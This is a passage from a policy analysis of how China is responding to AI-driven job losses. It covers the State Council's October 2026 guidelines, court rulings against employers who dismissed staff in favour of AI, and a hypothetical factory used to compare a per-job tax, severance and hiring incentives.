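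The warning seems realistic, given the government's targets. Xu reports that the labour ministry wants unemployment insurance to cover 255 million people by 2030, only 4 million more than in September 2026. It plans to add them mainly from small firms, social organisations and family businesses that employ staff. Even if it succeeds, most flexible workers will still have no unemployment insurance.

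## Comparing the tax with the measures China has adopted

Jiang's tax is still a suggestion. Chinese courts and arbitrators have ruled against several employers that replaced people with AI, and in October 2026 the State Council issued guidelines on AI and jobs. These measures are meant to slow or soften displacement without taxing it.

### The October guidelines

The guidelines, *关于适应人工智能技术发展助力构建就业友好型发展方式的意见* (2026), are dated 16 October, and the State Council's General Office published them a week later. Xinhua counts 18 tasks in six areas, mostly about creating jobs, training workers and improving job services. Under the guidelines, officials should, for example, develop new occupations such as AI trainer and guide data labelling and smart-device manufacturing towards central and western China.

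Point 6 comes closest to restraining employers. It calls for officials to promote AI first in dangerous jobs and jobs with labour shortages, and to be careful about how widely, intensively and quickly labour-intensive industries adopt it. It also encourages companies to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers in advance and help them move to other jobs.

Under Point 7, when officials review an AI project in the field of "market access" that could have a large impact on employment, they should assess the risk to jobs at the same time. "Market access" probably refers to business that companies need official approval to enter. For other AI projects, officials should assess the risk as local conditions suggest.

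None of this creates new duties for companies. The State Council addressed the document to provincial governments and central ministries, and it mostly "encourages" or "guides" companies. Labour departments and planning agencies at each level coordinate the work, but there are no penalties for ignoring the document. In *人工智能就业风险审查*, Zhang Ying (2026) points out that it doesn't define a large impact or explain how to measure one. Zhang expects more detailed rules to make the assessment a practical requirement within one or two years.

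That may be optimistic. In *关于进一步做好新形势下就业创业工作的意见* (2015), the State Council had already called for a system to assess how public investment and major projects affect employment. Other things being equal, projects that created more and better jobs were to get priority. In its new five-year employment plan, the government still promises to improve such assessments, so progress has probably been slow.

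None of the 18 points mentions tax. Point 15 concerns income distribution, but it covers matters such as pay for AI specialists, not transfers from companies to displaced workers. Point 14 is closer to Jiang's idea because it calls for using the gains from AI to protect jobs and living standards, but it doesn't specify how the state would collect those gains.

Zhang and Fan (2026), in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*, describe the guidelines as a shift from responding to layoffs to acting before they happen. But acting early costs money, and the State Council sets no budget for buffer periods. A plan by the retailer JD.com shows the difficulty of acting early. The company intends to send 700,000 couriers and other manual workers to vocational schools to learn robot maintenance. Zhang Ying reports that such work is likely to provide only about 10,000 jobs,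 or one for every 70 trainees, and that most companies have less money than JD.com to spend on retraining.

The guidelines could be more useful as a source of evidence. Point 17 calls for a special survey to track the spread of AI, the jobs it creates and replaces, and changes in the skills employers want. If the survey also recorded what displaced workers earn afterwards, it would provide the most important figure for setting a tax rate.

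### No known official reply to Jiang

No official response to Jiang's proposal is known as of early December 2026. The guidelines develop part of the five-year employment plan, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026), and are not a reply to the proposal. The State Council issued the plan on 11 June, six days before Jiang spoke at the Caixin summit.

People close to the government have discussed AI's effect on jobs without endorsing or rejecting the tax. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that Wei Qijia, a researcher at the state think tank where Shan Zhiguang also works, suggested regulating unnecessary displacement that brings no corresponding social benefit. That resembles the economic case for taxing replacements that cost society more than they save, but Wei spoke of regulation, not a tax. On 2 December Jia Kang, a former head of the finance ministry's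 research institute, called for policies that put employment first. Caixin's *贾康：AI冲击就业已是事实 要落实就业优先政策* (2026) quotes him describing much of China's flexible work as forced rather than chosen, but doesn't mention Jiang's tax.

### The push to spread AI

The State Council is also trying to spread AI quickly. In August 2025 it launched the AI Plus initiative, which promotes the use of AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets targets of more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

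AI Plus also has a passage on jobs, which recommends using AI where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, assessing risks to employment, and directing innovation towards areas that could create many jobs. The October guidelines repeat much of this, and their first point calls for implementing AI Plus in depth, so the two policies are compatible as written.

The national target for AI adoption and the instruction to be careful about jobs conflict when a local official has to choose between them, for example if a city's factories could raise their use of AI quickly by replacing thousands of workers. The target has a number and a date, while the instruction about jobs is only general. Adoption is also moving fast. Zhejiang Daily's *从“人机之争”到“人机协作”* (2026) cites an official report in which the share of industrial companies using large models and AI agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5%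 in 2025.

Commentators disagree about whether the guidelines call for slower AI adoption at all. Farquharson thinks they do, and considers it new for a body of this rank to call for restraint so clearly, though he still finds that overall policy strongly favours spreading AI. Beijing Daily's *应对人工智能就业冲击务必要“早一步”* (2026) says that "slowing" displacement means helping workers prepare earlier, not slowing the technology. Farquharson's reading fits the wording better, since officials can hardly be careful about the pace of AI without sometimes delaying it. But the Beijing Daily commentary may better predict how officials will behave, because it appeared in the capital's Party newspaper.

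The call for caution may also not cover many of the workers Jiang has in mind. It applies to labour-intensive industries, which the guidelines don't define, but the term is usually used more for industries like garment manufacturing than for banking. AI Plus promotes agents in software, finance, law and business services, where many of the exposed office jobs are.

### Dismissals over AI

Courts offer workers more than the guidelines do, because an employer has to obey a judgment. Most of the cases depend on Article 40(3) of the Labour Contract Law, which lets an employer dismiss someone when a major change in "objective circumstances" has made the contract impossible to perform and the two sides have failed to agree on changes to it. The employer must give 30 days' written notice or an extra month's pay. It must also pay severance, normally one month's pay for each year of service, and Article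 87 doubles this if the dismissal was unlawful.

The best-known case comes from Hangzhou. A man surnamed Zhou led quality checks on an AI model's answers at a financial technology company. When the company decided that the AI could do the checking itself, it offered him an ordinary post at 15,000 yuan a month, down from 25,000. He refused, and the company dismissed him in January 2025. In April 2026 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court published its final ruling, which held that bringing in AI was a business decision, not a major change in objective circumstances. The company had to pay him more than 260,000 yuan, over ten months of his old salary.

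An arbitration panel in Beijing had already reached the same conclusion about a company that automated its map data collection and dismissed a data collector. The panel found that the company had chosen to adopt AI and could not pass the risk on to the worker.

In Guangzhou, a company dismissed a graphic designer surnamed Wei, arguing that AI could do the work. The company had created new posts for designers who handle whole projects, but could not prove that it had offered Wei one or provided any training. The court ordered it to pay about 35,000 yuan on top of the 41,000 it had already paid. In *公司以“AI替岗”裁员，法官详解为何解雇违法* (2026), the judge, Chen Shiyuan, allowed that such dismissals could sometimes be lawful. She said AI could count as a major change if its takeover of a job were unforeseeable, irresistible and beyond the employer's reasonable control. The work would also have to be permanently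 gone, with no realistic prospect of keeping the worker through training or a transfer.

The outcome of a case in the city of Yantai depended more on how the company had handled the dismissal. In September 2024 the company told a cashier surnamed Kang that smarter finance software had made the post unnecessary. It had judged Kang unfit for its other vacancies before the talks began, and its own trade union objected in writing. The rest of the finance department carried on as before. *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工* (2026), on a Yantai news site, reports that the court awarded Kang another 78,000 yuan.

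The principle behind these rulings is somewhat inconsistent. Chen gives a company's relocation or merger as examples of objective changes, but companies often choose those too. The rulings also don't show how often employers lose, because courts and labour bureaus select the cases they publicise. A Beijing judge told Workers' Daily in June that disputes involving AI were still a small, though growing, share of labour cases.

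Employers may have a stronger argument when they dismiss many people at once. Article 41 allows layoffs of at least 20 people, or at least 10% of the workforce, on grounds that include "major technological innovation". Shen Jianfeng, a law professor in Beijing, argues in Workers' Daily's *你的岗位会被人工智能替代吗？* (2026) that replacement by AI belongs under this article and not under Article 40(3). If he is right, a company might be able to lay off 20 clerks because of AI even though it can't lawfully dismiss just one for that reason. A lawyer interviewed by the newspaper knew of few such layoffs, because the standard is unclear and the procedure is strict and expensive.

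Companies can also avoid naming AI as the reason for a dismissal. Zhang Ying explains that if an employer cites poor performance or a reorganisation, the court mostly checks whether the employer followed the right procedure. A company that admits to replacing people with AI is therefore more likely to lose than one that hides it. When three people with AI can do the work of ten, the job still exists, so it is hard to show which of the other seven lost their jobs to AI.

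Companies can most easily avoid the rulings by shrinking their workforce without dismissing employees. In *AI时代，不敢裁员也不愿招聘* (2026), a business blogger describes companies that cut outsourced staff, stop recruiting graduates and ask teams to cover a vacancy with AI for three months before hiring a replacement. This fits Zhang Dandan's finding that hiring freezes are more common than layoffs. The rulings may even encourage such freezes, since employers who expect trouble dismissing people have a reason to hire fewer.

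Winning in court doesn't restore the job either. Zhang Ying reports that more than a year later, Zhou had not found work that matched his old job. One man's experience proves little, but it is the kind of difficulty Jiang described.

### Cai Fang's incentives and penalties

Cai Fang would intervene earlier, while companies are still deciding what kind of AI to build. *China urged to steer AI toward job creation with incentives, penalties* (Li, 2026) reports that Cai called in June for incentives and penalties to get developers to create AI that assists workers instead of replacing them.

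Cai had explained the reasoning in *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* (2025). New jobs may be fewer than those AI destroys and may come later, but Cai thinks the balance depends on how people direct the technology's development. Employing fewer people is only one way to raise productivity, and higher productivity is not the only purpose of innovation. Cai therefore wants law and policy to make employment a priority throughout the development of AI.

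A charge for each job replaced could serve as one of Cai's penalties, and a hiring credit as one of the incentives. Neither has to target developers. Rewarding a developer for building AI that assists workers would be difficult, because customers decide whether to use it to help their staff or to replace them. A penalty on the employer avoids this problem but takes effect after the technology is on sale.

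At the Bund Summit in October, Cai also recommended developing low-productivity services that would attract many more customers if they became cheaper. Home care for older people may be an example. If AI halved the cost of organising a visit and families then booked three times as many visits, the industry would need more carers.

### A factory with 200 inspectors

A hypothetical factory illustrates how each measure would work. It has 1,000 staff and plans to replace its 200 quality inspectors with AI. As in the earlier example, each inspector earns 80,000 yuan a year and costs the factory 100,000 with contributions. The AI costs 80,000 yuan a year per post and adds 30,000 in value by improving the parts. The factory would gain 50,000 yuan a year per post, or 10 million in total.

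| | Tax on each job replaced | Prior assessment | Dismissal rules | Hiring incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Employers know the cost beforehand and pay after the loss | Before the loss | Mostly after dismissal, though the risk of a claim can deter it | Whenever an employer hires, often after a loss elsewhere |
| Money for the state | Yes | None | None; the worker gets the money | None; the state pays |
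| Who bears the cost first | Employer | Employer, if officials delay the project | Employer | Taxpayers |
| Ways to evade or exploit it | Outsource jobs or blame something other than AI | Split the project or understate the losses | Give another reason or stop hiring | Dismiss staff, then claim for replacements |

A prior assessment may never happen. Buying inspection equipment doesn't necessarily require market-entry approval, so an assessment could depend on whether the city thought one worthwhile. If the city did, the factory could present the change as four separate projects, each affecting 50 people. A conscientious official could ask the factory to spread the replacements over two years or train some inspectors to maintain the equipment, but the guidelines provide no penalty if the factory refuses.

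Suppose the factory agreed to a buffer period and kept all 200 inspectors for an extra six months. It would give up 5 million yuan, or 25,000 yuan per inspector, slightly more than the 20,000-yuan charge used in earlier examples. But if the equipment takes six months to install anyway, the factory could give the inspectors six months' warning at almost no cost.

Dismissing the inspectors one by one under Article 40(3) would be risky after the Hangzhou ruling, so with 200 layoffs the factory would try Article 41. It would have to explain its plan to the union or the whole workforce 30 days in advance, hear their views and report the plan to the labour department, which doesn't have to approve it. If the inspectors had worked there for ten years on average, severance would come to about 67,000 yuan each, or 13.3 million in total, which the factory would recover in 16 months. If a court found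 the layoffs unlawful, the bill would double to 26.7 million and take 32 months to recover.

Severance therefore already works somewhat like Jiang's compensation fee. It makes replacing workers more expensive, and the money goes directly to the people who lose their jobs. Lawful severance also doesn't require proof that AI caused the job loss. A one-off charge of 20,000 yuan per job would add 4 million yuan to the factory's costs, less than a third of the lawful severance. The charge probably wouldn't change the factory's decision, but it would pay for eight months of unemployment benefits for each inspector.

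A higher tax could do harm if officials set it without accounting for severance. With the annual tax of 40,000 yuan per post from the earlier example, the factory gains only 10,000 yuan per post a year. It would need almost seven years to recover the severance, and might abandon an upgrade that was worth making. The right tax is lower when employers already have to pay severance.

A hiring credit of 10,000 yuan per worker would give the factory nothing, because it is cutting jobs. Other employers could claim a total of 2 million yuan if they created jobs for all 200 inspectors. To persuade the factory to keep them, the state would have to pay it more than the 10 million yuan a year it would gain from the AI.

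The factory has a cheaper option than any of these, which is to move inspectors into jobs that other staff leave. If a fifth of its staff leave each year, 40 inspectors and 160 people from other departments will go of their own accord. The factory can fill those 160 other jobs with the remaining inspectors instead of recruiting. It would owe no severance, and no one would have grounds to sue for dismissal. The judges advise employers to retrain and transfer people, so in a sense this is how the rules should work.

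But the factory would still employ 200 fewer people, and those it would otherwise have recruited would bear the loss. The guidelines offer them training and help finding work, but they cannot claim severance, and many of those straight out of college cannot claim unemployment insurance either. A tax on dismissals would raise nothing for them. A charge of 20,000 yuan for each net job lost would raise 4 million yuan, but the state would have to decide which job seekers should get the money, since nobody can know whom the factory would have hired.
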